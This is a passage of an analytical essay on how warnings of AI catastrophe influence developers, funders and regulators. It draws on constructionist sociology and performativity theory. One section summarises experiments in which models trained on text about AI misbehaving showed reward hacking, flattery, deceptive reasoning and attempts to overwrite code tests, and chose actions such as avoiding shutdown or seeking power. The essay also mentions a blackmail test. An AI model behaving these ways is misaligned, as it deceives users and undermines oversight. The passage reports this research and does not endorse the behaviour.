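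Hannigan warns that an incentive for one group can burden another and provoke sharp opposition. The Montreal Protocol reduced this problem by restricting trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave governments a reason to join. A treaty to limit AI might need similar restrictions on trade in advanced chips.

### What the list cannot explain

AI catastrophe meets two of Hannigan's six conditions and partly meets the other four. This count does not measure how well it fits overall, because Hannigan does not say how much each condition matters. Weak economic incentives, for example, might outweigh having many good popularisers.

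Most of Hannigan's examples are also successes. Testing whether a condition is necessary requires looking for problems that succeeded without it, and testing whether the six together are enough requires looking for failures that met them all. The book does discuss some failures. Untreated sewage from Canadian cities got little coverage, although a campaigner compared the daily volume to 32 oil tankers the size of the *Exxon Valdez*. *Environmental Sociology* (Betts 1997), a review of the first edition, describes the book's case study of bovine growth hormone, which makes cows produce more milk. Campaigners never established the hormone as a full environmental problem, partly because they could not connect it with social justice, which is not one of the six conditions. If social justice matters as much as this case suggests, alliances over jobs and data centres may help claims about AI more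 than another scientific panel would.

None of the six conditions refers to the state of the environment, although Hannigan accepts elsewhere that the severity of a problem can affect a claim's success. Woodgate and Redclift's *From a ‘Sociology of Nature’ to Environmental Sociology* (1998) argues that sociologists need to deal with material conditions as well as the claims people make about them. In the ozone case, the scientific evidence grew stronger partly because the ozone layer was getting thinner.

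The list also explains how problems gain recognition better than it explains whether anyone acts on them. Hannigan cites research showing that environmental movements have been much better at getting onto the political agenda than at getting their policies adopted, especially when those policies would take resources from large businesses and state agencies. Officials can also drop a recognised problem by asking for more research or redefining it as something less threatening. Climate change has arguably met all six conditions for decades, yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 50% higher than in 1990.

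Ozone depletion was easier to act on because fairly few companies made CFCs, substitutes were on the way, and governments could count the tonnes produced. A halt to training the largest AI models would also involve only a few companies, but there would be no substitutes for those models, and governments have not yet agreed on what they would count.

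## Do predictions of AI catastrophe change what they predict?

Predictions about AI can affect their subject more directly than chemists' predictions about CFCs could. The people who build, fund and regulate AI hear these predictions, and developers train AI systems on text that includes them, whereas nothing chemists said could change how chlorine reacts with ozone.

### Promises and warnings as resources

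Sociologists of expectations study how statements about the future affect the present. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this as looking at the future rather than into it. Their main case was transplanting animal organs into people, a field that needed money and researchers long before it had a treatment to offer. They draw on Harro van Lente's argument that technological promises "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions". Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy*, describe a resulting cycle in which funders who believe a promise give researchers money and a protected space to work in, and the promise then becomes a requirement for the researchers. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a double issue of a journal devoted to the subject.

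Warnings can attract resources in the same way, as the growth of the AI safety community shows. Its donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But a forecast can attract money and still be wrong. Brown and Michael note that many confidently predicted technologies never arrived.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy. In his example, depositors hear a false rumour that a sound bank is failing and ruin it by withdrawing their money. A self-defeating prophecy prevents what it predicts, as when drivers hear a forecast of heavy traffic and stay at home.

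The sociologist Donald MacKenzie developed a more detailed set of distinctions by studying options, contracts that give the holder a right to buy or sell shares at a set price. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton, son of the sociologist Robert K. Merton, published a model of what options should cost. MacKenzie and Bamford recount in *Counterperformativity* that when an options exchange opened in Chicago that year, prices were 30 to 40 per cent above the model's figures. One early user told Scholes that the model was a joke. Scholes convinced him that it was right, and the user set out to profit by selling the overpriced options. As more traders used the model, they helped bring prices closer to its figures.

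Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, quotes MacKenzie's definitions, which the table restates for forecasts about AI.

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic performativity | People use the forecast | A minister quotes it in a speech |
| Effective performativity | Its use has some effect | A foundation moves money to AI safety |
| Barnesian performativity | Its use makes the world more like the forecast | Fear of a race starts a race |
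| Counterperformativity | Its use makes the world less like the forecast | A warning leads to safeguards that work |

"Barnesian" refers to the sociologist Barry Barnes. Mäki objects to the word "performativity". The philosopher J. L. Austin used "performative" for statements such as "I promise", where saying the words is the act. A published price model, by contrast, affects prices only if people learn it, trust it and trade on it. MacKenzie and Bamford agree that these effects are causal, which means a researcher has to trace each step.

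Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, writes that the weakest kind of performativity is too easy to find, since people produce every market and institution by acting on ideas. For instance, Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement, but this shows only that she used it. It is much harder to show that a warning made catastrophe more or less likely.

### Does fear sell AI?

Critics who call the warnings a sales pitch argue that a forecast can enrich a company whether or not it comes true. Critics of a technology can also help sell it, which is what Lee Vinsel meant by "criti-hype". *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of emotion AI, software that is supposed to detect people's feelings. A campaign against its most frightening uses can imply that it works, which helps its makers sell it to employers.

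Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI with older industries. At a meeting in December 1953, American cigarette executives decided to respond to evidence of harm by calling for more research. The nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents. AI executives instead advertise a future danger, which in Kayser-Bril's view makes present harms look small and the companies look indispensable. The comparison shows that their behaviour is unusual, but executives who sincerely believed in the danger would also behave differently from cigarette makers.

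Kayser-Bril argues mostly from timing. He says that US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks, whereas von der Leyen warned of extinction in 2023 and praised voluntary rules moments later. But the European Parliament's draft report of May 2016 had already mentioned the survival of the species. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also gave makers of the most capable general-purpose models extra duties that the Commission had not proposed in 2021. If companies hoped that the warnings would spare them regulation, that hope was only partly fulfilled.

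Internal documents would be much better evidence. Historians can prove the tobacco industry's strategy because a tobacco company wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." The nearest equivalent for AI is an Anthropic investor pitch that TechCrunch obtained in April 2023. In it, Anthropic predicted that AI models could automate large parts of the economy and that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. In the lines TechCrunch quoted, Anthropic promoted power and profit and did not mention extinction, but one pitch is not enough to establish what executives told investors in private.

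Evidence that warnings attract investment would have to show that investors pay more after a warning than after a similar product announcement without one. This is difficult to test because companies often release a model and warn about it on the same day, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when their leaders signed the 2023 statement.

Executives' statements fit poorly with the explanation that warnings of AI catastrophe are marketing. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, when he had much more to sell, he said he did not think everyone would go extinct. The heads of Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, who also profit from AI, have mostly dismissed the danger, although they would have reason to encourage fear if it raised the value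 of AI companies.

The weaker claim that warnings earn trust rather than sales is better supported. In an October 2024 essay on AI's benefits, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had until then talked mostly about risks, partly because companies that praise AI can sound like propagandists. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that by listing such reasons he exempted himself from criticism of hype before adding to the hype. His explanation shows that he had thought about how praise and warnings would each sound, but not that the company stressed danger in order to seem honest.

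Outsiders also find it hard to tell a sales pitch from an early report. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the big labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so they often warn about progress that nobody else can check. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model's abilities had increased so much. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites this as an example of executives calling AI dangerous, a narrative that it says helps to hold off regulators. But Britain's AI Security Institute later reported that the model was the first to beat its small, weakly defended test network, so Anthropic's claim about the model's abilities had substance.

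Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These restrictions are evidence against the idea that talk of danger reliably protects companies, although they do not show what the companies expected. Officials may also have been reacting to the models' abilities rather than to anyone's warning.

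Repeated warnings may also lose their effect. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) accuses Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger of criti-hype but offers no evidence that either wanted to promote a product. He argues more convincingly that people who hear one alarming prediction after another can no longer tell whether a warning reflects a real catastrophe or an upcoming share sale. Jones himself thinks that AI could help to build biological weapons, so he has reason to want people to keep listening to warnings.

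### Labs founded out of fear

Private emails, made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, give much better evidence that fear helped to create the company. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In September 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, reminded Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that he feared Demis Hassabis of Google-owned DeepMind might create one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental tasks.

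Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) says that Anthropic is not confident advanced AI will turn out well, and that some safety research requires access to the most capable models. The company therefore builds such models itself. The document is weaker evidence than the emails because Anthropic wrote it for the public, two years after the founding.

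People who warned about AI may have helped speed up its development without meaning to. In February 2023 Altman posted that Eliezer Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to speed up AGI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was in a position to know why he had started OpenAI, though he may also have been teasing a critic.

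This is the best AI example of Barnesian performativity. People feared that competition would make AI developers careless, and they responded by founding new labs, which increased the competition. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT then led Google to announce a rival chatbot within about ten weeks. But the founders also acted because they expected AI to be enormously valuable. Google was already investing heavily in AI, and in 2017 its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Without OpenAI, the race might have started later or been less intense, but it would probably still have happened.

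The forecast has also come true only in part, because there is a race but there has been no catastrophe. New labs can reduce the danger if they develop precautions that others copy. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar policies. Whether Anthropic's founding made a disaster more or less likely depends on how much it sped up the race and how much it improved safeguards, and nobody has measured either.

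### Forecasts that leave people out

Academic papers on AI catastrophe seldom consider effects of this kind. For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 for terms combining AI with existential risk or loss of control. They found 233 records, removed 45 duplicates and screened the remaining abstracts, which left 110 papers. They read those in full and excluded another 29. At least two of the three researchers read each of the final 81.

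They looked for assumptions that the papers relied on without defending:

- Many papers treat AI as a competitor to humans and take success at games or benchmarks as a sign of general ability.
- A considerable share link loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and some assume that more computing will eventually produce these.
- Calculated dates and probabilities are very common. One paper sets 5 per cent as a minimum acceptable level of risk, for example.
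- Almost none discuss chips, investment, ownership or politics. AI simply becomes more capable, as if nobody had to pay for it.

The last assumption matters most here, because a forecast that leaves out investors and governments cannot account for how they react to it. Bareis and colleagues also suggest that readers feel pressure from a number, because saying that a measure would cut the risk by a given percentage implies that somebody should take it.

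Their review describes how common each assumption is with words such as "many" and gives no counts. The databases they searched leave out the forums, books and reports where AI safety researchers have published much of their work. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the search did not capture every scientific view. The assumption about consciousness weakens particular papers but not the whole case, since Nick Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals does not depend on it.

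Bareis and colleagues are less careful in describing the influence of these ideas. They write that J. D. Vance's ties to Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy, but Andreessen and Vance have both publicly disparaged such worries.

### Warnings that people heed

A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can look mistaken afterwards. Programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail when 2000 began. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and little went wrong. Some people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, and pointed to Italy, which had prepared late and also had few serious failures. Those who credited the repairs replied that such countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had already repaired.

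MacKenzie and Bamford describe a deliberate version of this effect in finance. Models associated with the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot assume that extreme price movements are much more common than the standard model allows. People in the industry adopted these models to make such movements less likely.

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-2 in 2019 shows how hard it is to judge an AI warning by its results. In February the company withheld the full version of the language model because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and then the whole model in November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. That finding could mean that the delay gave others time to prepare, or that there was little danger to prevent.

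Researchers can partly solve this problem for misuse by testing the same model with its safeguards on and off. They can't make a similar comparison for extinction, because they can't observe what would have happened without the warnings. People who warn of extinction can still say in advance what they expect to happen if nobody acts, and by when. Otherwise, they could credit their warnings whenever a year passes without a catastrophe.

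### When models learn from the warnings

Developers train language models on text from the internet, which includes decades of stories and research about AI turning against people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, suggests that this text could be self-fulfilling, because a model could learn as a fact that powerful AI tends to misbehave and then act accordingly. The paper proposes filtering "AI doom" text out of the training data, though this might make models less capable.

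The paper cites *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), an experiment by Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. Hu and colleagues trained some models on invented documents stating that Anthropic's Claude often does this, and others on documents stating that it never does. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking. After brief further training, the first group flattered users more, reasoned more deceptively and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests meant to check their code. More realistic safety training removed the worst of this behaviour, but some milder effects remained.

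Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than leading commercial models, and learned from about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. The versions differed mainly in what this text said about AI. For one version, the researchers removed most discussion of AI by replacing about 9 per cent of the documents. For two others, they kept the ordinary text and added invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly in one version and well in the other.

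They then gave the models 4,174 situations, each with one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown or seeking power. They had written the extra documents to match 2,671 of these situations, and they used the other 1,503 to test whether the effects spread beyond the situations the documents covered.

| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, separate questions |
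|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that warnings do harm is weaker than the table suggests. The rise from 45 to 51 per cent leaves the model close to the 50 per cent it would score by guessing, and there was no rise on the separate questions. Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the filter removed neutral and favourable text as well as alarming text. Adding good examples produced a much larger improvement, which also appeared on the separate questions.

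The researchers then gave every model the same further training in following instructions and avoiding harm. When they also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra documents about AI behaving badly did slightly better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. The harmful effect did last in other versions, where they added such documents only near the end of the first stage of training.

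Choosing between two written answers is also very different from controlling a computer for hours, which models of this size cannot do. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat each training run and did not use the reinforcement learning that companies now rely on. Their results make it more plausible that Claude Opus 4 was following a familiar plot in the blackmail test, but do not show that it was.

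If larger models behave the same way, the remedy would not require people to stop writing about AI catastrophe. Adding good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI, and adding them only in the last 1 per cent of training worked almost as well as using them throughout. The additions lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Many of the most useful documents described an AI considering a harmful action before rejecting it, so their writers needed a clear idea of what could go wrong.

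## What divides strict from contextual constructionists?

Strict and contextual constructionists disagree about whether a researcher who studies claims may use facts about the conditions those claims describe. Strict constructionists study what people say about a condition and try to assume nothing about the condition itself. Contextual constructionists think facts about the condition can help explain why people make a claim and can show whether it is sound. A researcher needs such facts to show that a prediction changed anything, because that requires knowing something about the world before and after people made it.

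The dispute grew out of a 1985 article by Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch. Woolgar, a British sociologist of science, came to McGill University in Montreal in 1979 as a visiting professor and taught a course on social problems while Malcolm Spector was on leave. Pawluch, then a graduate student, was his teaching assistant. They concluded that constructionists were breaking their own rules.

### Ontological gerrymandering

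Woolgar and Pawluch examined how constructionists argued, rather than the problems they wrote about. They found a pattern with three steps:

1. The analyst says, or takes for granted, that a condition has stayed the same.
2. The analyst shows that people have defined it differently at different times.
3. The analyst concludes that the condition cannot explain the new definition, and credits social causes such as a reform movement or an ambitious profession.

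The conclusion follows only if the condition really did stay the same. Saying that it did is a factual claim, and the analyst has promised to study other people's factual claims without making any. *The Constructionist as Claims-Maker* (Puddephatt, 2021) describes a variant in which the analyst says that the condition improved while alarm about it grew, for example that car crashes became rarer as people became more worried about them.

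Woolgar and Pawluch called this practice "ontological gerrymandering". Ontology is the study of what exists, and politicians gerrymander when they draw electoral boundaries to help their own side. Analysts draw a boundary between statements that are open to doubt and statements that are not, and put it where it suits their own argument.

Spector and John Kitsuse had done this themselves when they argued that claims and policies about marijuana had changed although the drug had not. Anyone who says that audiences began to laugh at *Reefer Madness* while marijuana stayed the same makes the same assumption. Puddephatt objects that marijuana probably did change, because growers raised its content of THC, the main intoxicating ingredient. Much of that increase came after the period Spector and Kitsuse were discussing, so it does not refute them. But they assumed the drug was constant, which a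 chemist could have tested.

Woolgar and Pawluch's best-known example was Stephen Pfohl's 1977 study of the "discovery" of child abuse. Hier (2019), in *Social Problems and the Contextual Compromise*, explains that Pfohl began with the age-old practice of child beating, which most people had regarded as necessary discipline. From the nineteenth century, reformers such as the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children increasingly treated it as deviant. In the mid-twentieth century, doctors gave it a medical name.

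Pfohl wanted to know why those particular doctors did so. Family physicians were close to the parents and reluctant to get involved in a legal matter. Paediatric radiologists, who examined children's X-rays, had no such ties and stood to gain professionally from an important discovery. Woolgar and Pawluch accepted this kind of history, but objected that Pfohl treated "discipline" and "child abuse" as labels that needed explaining while using "child beating" as a neutral name for something that never changed. Without a measure of how often and how severely parents beat their children in each period, nobody can rule out that doctors noticed more injuries because more occurred.

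Puddephatt finds three aims in Woolgar and Pawluch's 1985 article: to describe how constructionists build a persuasive argument, to point out the inconsistency in it, and to raise the possibility that nobody can explain anything about society without some such inconsistency. Most of their critics took up only the inconsistency and tried to remove it. Woolgar and Pawluch had asked, "What would an argument free from ontological gerrymandering look like?", but they had not promised that there could be one.

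Sociologists still disagree about what Woolgar and Pawluch's article recommended. Hier thinks they wanted their colleagues to return to Spector and Kitsuse's original rule. Woolgar later wrote that they had not simply been scolding people for an error, since that would imply there was a better way. More disciplined analysts could avoid gerrymandering if it is a mistake, but would only hide it better if it is unavoidable.

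### The strict answer

In their 1993 paper on the language of social problems, Peter Ibarra and Kitsuse tried to remove the temptation to gerrymander. Even the phrase "putative condition" had encouraged analysts to look past the claim to any condition behind it. Ibarra and Kitsuse replaced it with "condition-categories", the terms that participants themselves use for what troubles them. A strict study of child abuse would trace the term "child abuse" through speeches, news stories and protests, noting the figures of speech used with it and the standard replies to it. The analyst would never need to say whether parents had changed their behaviour.

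Strict constructionists leave it to others to decide whether something is harmful, and study how people come to see it as a problem. Pawluch has defended this restraint for decades. In her view, it keeps sociologists from adopting the political aims of the people they study or announcing conclusions too early. Puddephatt cites a similar argument about genetically modified food, that a sociologist who took a firm side while scientists still disagreed could easily turn out to be wrong.

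Pawluch now accepts that nobody can be perfectly strict and calls her own approach "stricter". Puddephatt's main objection explains why, since researchers have no direct access to what claimants mean and have to infer it from recordings, transcripts and printed words, just as criminologists infer crime rates from police records. People misspeak, and others quote them out of context. So if strict constructionists treat conditions as only putative, they should treat the content of claims as putative too.

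Puddephatt tests this on a 2012 article about "Stockholm syndrome" that Pawluch wrote with three colleagues. The term first described hostages who grew attached to their captors, and people later applied it to battered women, cult members and even pets. Pawluch and her colleagues took no position on whether the syndrome is a real psychological mechanism. But they stated as fact that the term came from a hostage case in Sweden, and they used news databases to chart its spread. They also argued that people use it to dismiss views they find incomprehensible. The journalist Yvonne Ridley, who converted to Islam after being held captive by the Taliban, complained that critics used the term to avoid taking her conversion seriously. Puddephatt admires the article but points out that its best parts are claims about how the world works.

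His argument shows that both kinds of knowledge rest on inference, but not that they are equally uncertain. Anyone can check whether a newspaper printed the words "Stockholm syndrome" in 1990, but there is no reliable way to count how many parents beat their children in 1850. A strict analyst can therefore defend the modest rule of relying on the evidence that is easiest to check. That rule justifies the chart of how the term spread, but not the more interesting conclusion about what people use it for.

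Other critics object to strict constructionism on moral grounds. The sociologist Lawrence Nichols (2019) describes critics who consider constructionism ethically compromised, or even evil, because it fails to resist what they see as obvious oppression. Ricardo Dello Buono, a former president of the Society for the Study of Social Problems, complained of a "docile and politically useless attitude of detached reflexivity". These objections do not show that a strict study reaches false conclusions. A sociologist can also analyse both sides of a dispute at work and campaign for one at home. The complaint is stronger when the people in the dispute have asked researchers which side the evidence supports, because a strict analyst cannot answer.

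### The contextual answer

Joel Best replied to Woolgar and Pawluch in a 1993 chapter, "But Seriously Folks". He argued that every study has to assume something about the world, so analysts should stop pretending otherwise and use the best evidence they have. He had already written in 1989 that "calling a statement a claim does not discredit it". Some claims are well founded, and an analyst who has the evidence may say so.

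Best's example was the American alarm about Satanism in the 1980s. Talk-show guests, police officers and self-described experts on ritual crime warned of blood cults that sexually abused and sacrificed people. Some claimed there were 50,000 or more sacrifices a year, when American police were recording about 20,000 murders in total. A strict constructionist can describe who made these claims and how, but in Best's view the strict rule prevents them from asking whether the cults existed, or why the alarm came in the 1980s and not in the 1960s. Best connected the alarm with other fears of the time, about serial killers, missing children, child sexual abuse and heavy-metal music.

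The strict rule would also limit Best's work on mutant statistics. A strict analyst could compare two texts and show that a writer had misquoted the figure for children killed by guns, but could not say that the resulting death toll was impossible.

Most researchers have followed Best, leaving strict constructionism a minority position. According to Hier, contextual constructionists have also assessed the claims the American government made about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction after the September 2001 attacks. Most readers wanted to know whether those claims were true, and an analyst who could only describe the government's rhetoric could not have told them.

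However, Best's answer is more a decision about how to work than a solution to the puzzle. Contextual constructionists still choose which statements to check and which to trust. An analyst who enjoys exposing false alarms may check every frightening number but not the reassuring ones, and each study could then be accurate while the collection as a whole misled. Claims-making also helps produce the facts that analysts rely on. In the 1960s, American states passed laws requiring doctors to report suspected child abuse. A rise in reports after such a law could mean that abuse had increased, or only that doctors were reporting more of it. An analyst who used those reports to test campaigners' claims would be relying on a measure that campaigners had helped to create.

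Hier also worries that if the conditions of the 1980s explain the alarm about Satanism, it is unclear what the claimants contributed beyond reflecting those conditions. Best can avoid this problem by treating conditions as one influence among several. Fear of serial killers made a story about murderous cults easier to believe, but somebody still had to invent the story and persuade a producer to broadcast it.

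Hier's own remedy is to return to *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), by Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann. They argued that people create institutions, such as marriage or money, and then experience them as facts they cannot wish away. A banknote has value only because people treat it as valuable, yet someone without money will go hungry. On this view, analysts do not have to choose between subjective definitions and objective reality, because definitions built into laws and habits are part of reality. This works well for the legal category of child abuse, which now determines what social workers can do, but it helps less with a broken arm, which exists whether or not anyone has a name for what caused it.

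### Context is also a claim

Some sociologists have tried to keep Best's interest in context without judging whether a condition is as bad as people say. In 2014 Jarrett Thibodeaux argued that existing versions of constructionism all rely on social conditions in some way, and that "social conditions must be brought back in". As Hier explains, he wanted sociologists to study the political and economic opportunities that make a claim more or less likely to succeed, not to go back to measuring harm. They could ask why the same claim became prominent early in one place and late or never in another.

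This kind of comparison would help with a weakness in natural histories of social problems, which mostly follow claims that succeeded. But it only moves the gerrymandering. The analyst no longer has to say how many children parents beat, but still has to make claims that people can dispute, such as how open a legislature was or how much money a movement had.

Nichols (2015), in *Contextual Understanding in Constructionism*, treats that dispute as part of what constructionists study. He complains that constructionists who carefully examine other people's definitions write about racism or the economic system as if these were "simply there". In his view, both claimants and analysts construct context by selecting a few of the countless circumstances that surround any event.

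People can act on very different ideas of the context of the same events. In 1993 American federal agents besieged the compound of the Branch Davidians, a religious group near Waco, Texas. Nichols suggests that the agents saw the group as part of a national rise in anti-government militias, while its members thought they were living in the last days of the Earth. More than 70 people died, and he believes the mismatch probably contributed.

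He calls groups' efforts to maintain such a picture "context work". Most of it happens out of public view, in meetings and publications for members, and it prepares them to interpret the next event in a familiar way. When the US Supreme Court ruled on political spending in *Citizens United* in 2010, liberals saw another gain for corporate power, and conservatives saw the defeat of a government that had tried to suppress a film. "Context gaming" is the deliberate use of a context for advantage. Nichols cites Philip Jenkins's research on serial murder, which found that some feminists had used the issue to gain recognition for the wider problem of violence against women.

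Analysts also do context work. Craig Reinarman and Harry Levine explained the American "crack crisis" of the 1980s by the rise of the New Right and the rivalry between the political parties. Nichols observes that they did not say why they had left out other contexts, such as the growing supply of drugs. A reader who learned that drugs had become much easier to get might find the alarm more reasonable. Analysts can also choose a context that will please journal editors and appointment committees.

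Nichols recommends that analysts examine their own assumptions as closely as they examine those of claimants. This is good advice, but it does not settle which contexts analysts should choose. He found that studies usually use between zero and three contexts, and admits there is no agreed way to weigh them. An analyst who examined every assumption behind every context would never finish, so even Nichols has to take some assumptions as given.

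### X-rays and paper trails

Jared Del Rosso starts from the things claimants use. He draws on the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who argued that scientific facts depend on networks of people, instruments, documents and natural objects. *Constructionism and the Textuality of Social Problems* (Del Rosso and Esala 2015) emphasizes texts, which preserve an account of a problem and carry it to people far away who can build on it. Del Rosso later proposed that sociologists study social problems as chains that link the places where people make claims.

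Puddephatt uses this idea to correct Pfohl. Besides having fewer ties to parents than family doctors had, the radiologists had X-rays, which could show the lasting physical harm that beatings had done. "Child abuse" covers the act that "child beating" names and also its long-term effects, some of which nobody had been able to see before. The new term was therefore more than a new label for something familiar, and X-rays were part of the reason for it.

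Analysts can also use chains to compare claims without declaring any of them true. Puddephatt's example is an American election. An official who says the count was sound can point to proof of citizenship, ballots, scanners, volunteers, accounting software and recounts in many districts. Someone who alleges fraud without evidence at any of these points has a much shorter chain, which makes the allegation less likely to be right.

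The length of a chain is not enough to judge a claim, though. A false statistic can pass through a hundred articles that each cite the one before, so an analyst has to trace it back to see whether anybody counted anything. Careful work with instruments can also mislead. In the nineteenth century, some of Félix Pouchet's experiments seemed to show life arising spontaneously in test tubes, until Louis Pasteur convinced most scientists that the tubes had been contaminated. An analyst who uses chains to judge claims like Pouchet's needs to know some biology, and is then close to Best's position again.

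### Open claims or permanent doubt

Puddephatt thinks sociologists should admit that they are claims-makers. He bases this on the American philosopher George Herbert Mead, who saw no sharp distinction between knowledge of people and knowledge of things. In both cases people act on their best guess, observe the results and revise the guess. Puddephatt would therefore drop the rule that conditions are always treated as putative and claims never are. He thinks the analyst should treat whatever is settled as fact and stay agnostic about whatever is still in serious dispute.

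His model is a study by Jerry Williams of oil and gas fracking in Texas. Everybody agreed that fracking and earthquakes had both increased, but they disagreed about whether the fracking had caused the earthquakes. Williams accepted the undisputed facts, stayed agnostic about the cause, and studied why people saw it differently.

Deciding which questions are settled is difficult. By the time Williams published his study in 2017, seismologists had linked several Texas earthquakes to the underground disposal of waste water from drilling. An analyst therefore needed some scientific judgement to tell whether the question was still open, and could get it wrong. Companies can also pay to prolong a dispute, as cigarette makers did, and analysts who stayed agnostic wherever people disagree would reward them for it. Puddephatt partly avoids this by giving weight to scientific agreement, for example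 on climate change. But experts can agree and be mistaken. In the 1970s the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, and his critics destroyed his credibility so thoroughly that funding for the search dried up. In 2016 other physicists announced that they had detected such waves with a far more sensitive instrument. This showed that the search had been worth continuing, although it did not vindicate Weber's readings.

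Woolgar drew almost the opposite lesson in 2022. He wrote that gerrymandering is always present, because nobody can doubt everything at once, and that trying to eliminate it is the wrong response. He praised Pawluch's "strident agnosticism", by which he meant refusing to accept any definition as final, even those that seem most ordinary. Woolgar thinks the settled matters that Puddephatt would have analysts leave alone are often the ones that most need challenging. *The politics of methodological reality practices of everyday life* (Braun and Randell, 2025) applies his view to the car, arguing that routinely calling road deaths "accidents" makes the violence of a whole transport system look like a series of isolated mishaps.

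Woolgar denies that this kind of agnosticism avoids politics, because rejecting every side's definition takes courage. He also remarks that conventional sociology has failed to solve the environmental crisis or any other large problem. Even if that is true, it isn't evidence that permanent doubt would do better. Someone who always asks whether things could be otherwise may notice what everybody else has missed, but can never say that a question has been answered.

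### One claim, seven treatments

The positions differ most clearly when applied to the same case. The table shows what each would allow an analyst to say about the claim that Satanic cults were sacrificing 50,000 Americans a year.

| Position | What the analyst could say |
|---|---|
| Strict (Ibarra and Kitsuse) | Claimants spoke of hidden evil and innocent victims, and opponents called them hysterical. Whether anyone died is not the analyst's question. |
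| Contextual (Best) | The figure is false, since it is more than double the number of recorded murders. It spread because Americans already feared serial killers and child abusers. |
| Opportunities (Thibodeaux) | The claim did better where television programmes competed for shocking guests and police forces paid for training in ritual crime. |
| Constructed context (Nichols) | Believers saw a time of moral collapse, and sceptics saw another witch-hunt. An analyst who calls it a panic has chosen a context too. |
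| Chains (Del Rosso) | The figure leads back to talks and interviews, and not to bodies, graves or lists of missing people. |
| Open claims-making (Puddephatt) | The evidence against the figure is strong enough to call it false, and the analyst should say so and be ready to revise that judgement. |
| Strident agnosticism (Woolgar) | Both the cult story and the official murder count depend on somebody's decisions about what to record, and the analyst should keep asking what each leaves out. |

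## Can this kind of analysis show whether the AI claims are true?

Knowing how people came to make a claim does not, by itself, show whether the claim is true. Philosophers call the mistake of assuming otherwise the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained how benzene behaves, and the dream was no reason to reject it. The same reasoning applies to claims with social origins. Turska and Ludwig (2023) note in *Back by popular demand, ontology* that sociologists of knowledge often insist on explaining true and false beliefs in the same way, so finding a social cause for a belief does not show that it is false.

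How a belief originated can still affect whether we should rely on it. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce imagines someone who believes that Napoleon lost at Waterloo and then discovers that the belief came from a pill. The pill would have produced the same belief whoever had won, so the person should stop relying on it until other evidence turns up, even though Napoleon did lose. This is a debunking argument, which removes a reason for believing something without giving a reason to believe the opposite. To debunk the warnings about AI, a critic has to show that people would have made them whether or not there was a danger.

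### How much should a warning change anyone's mind?

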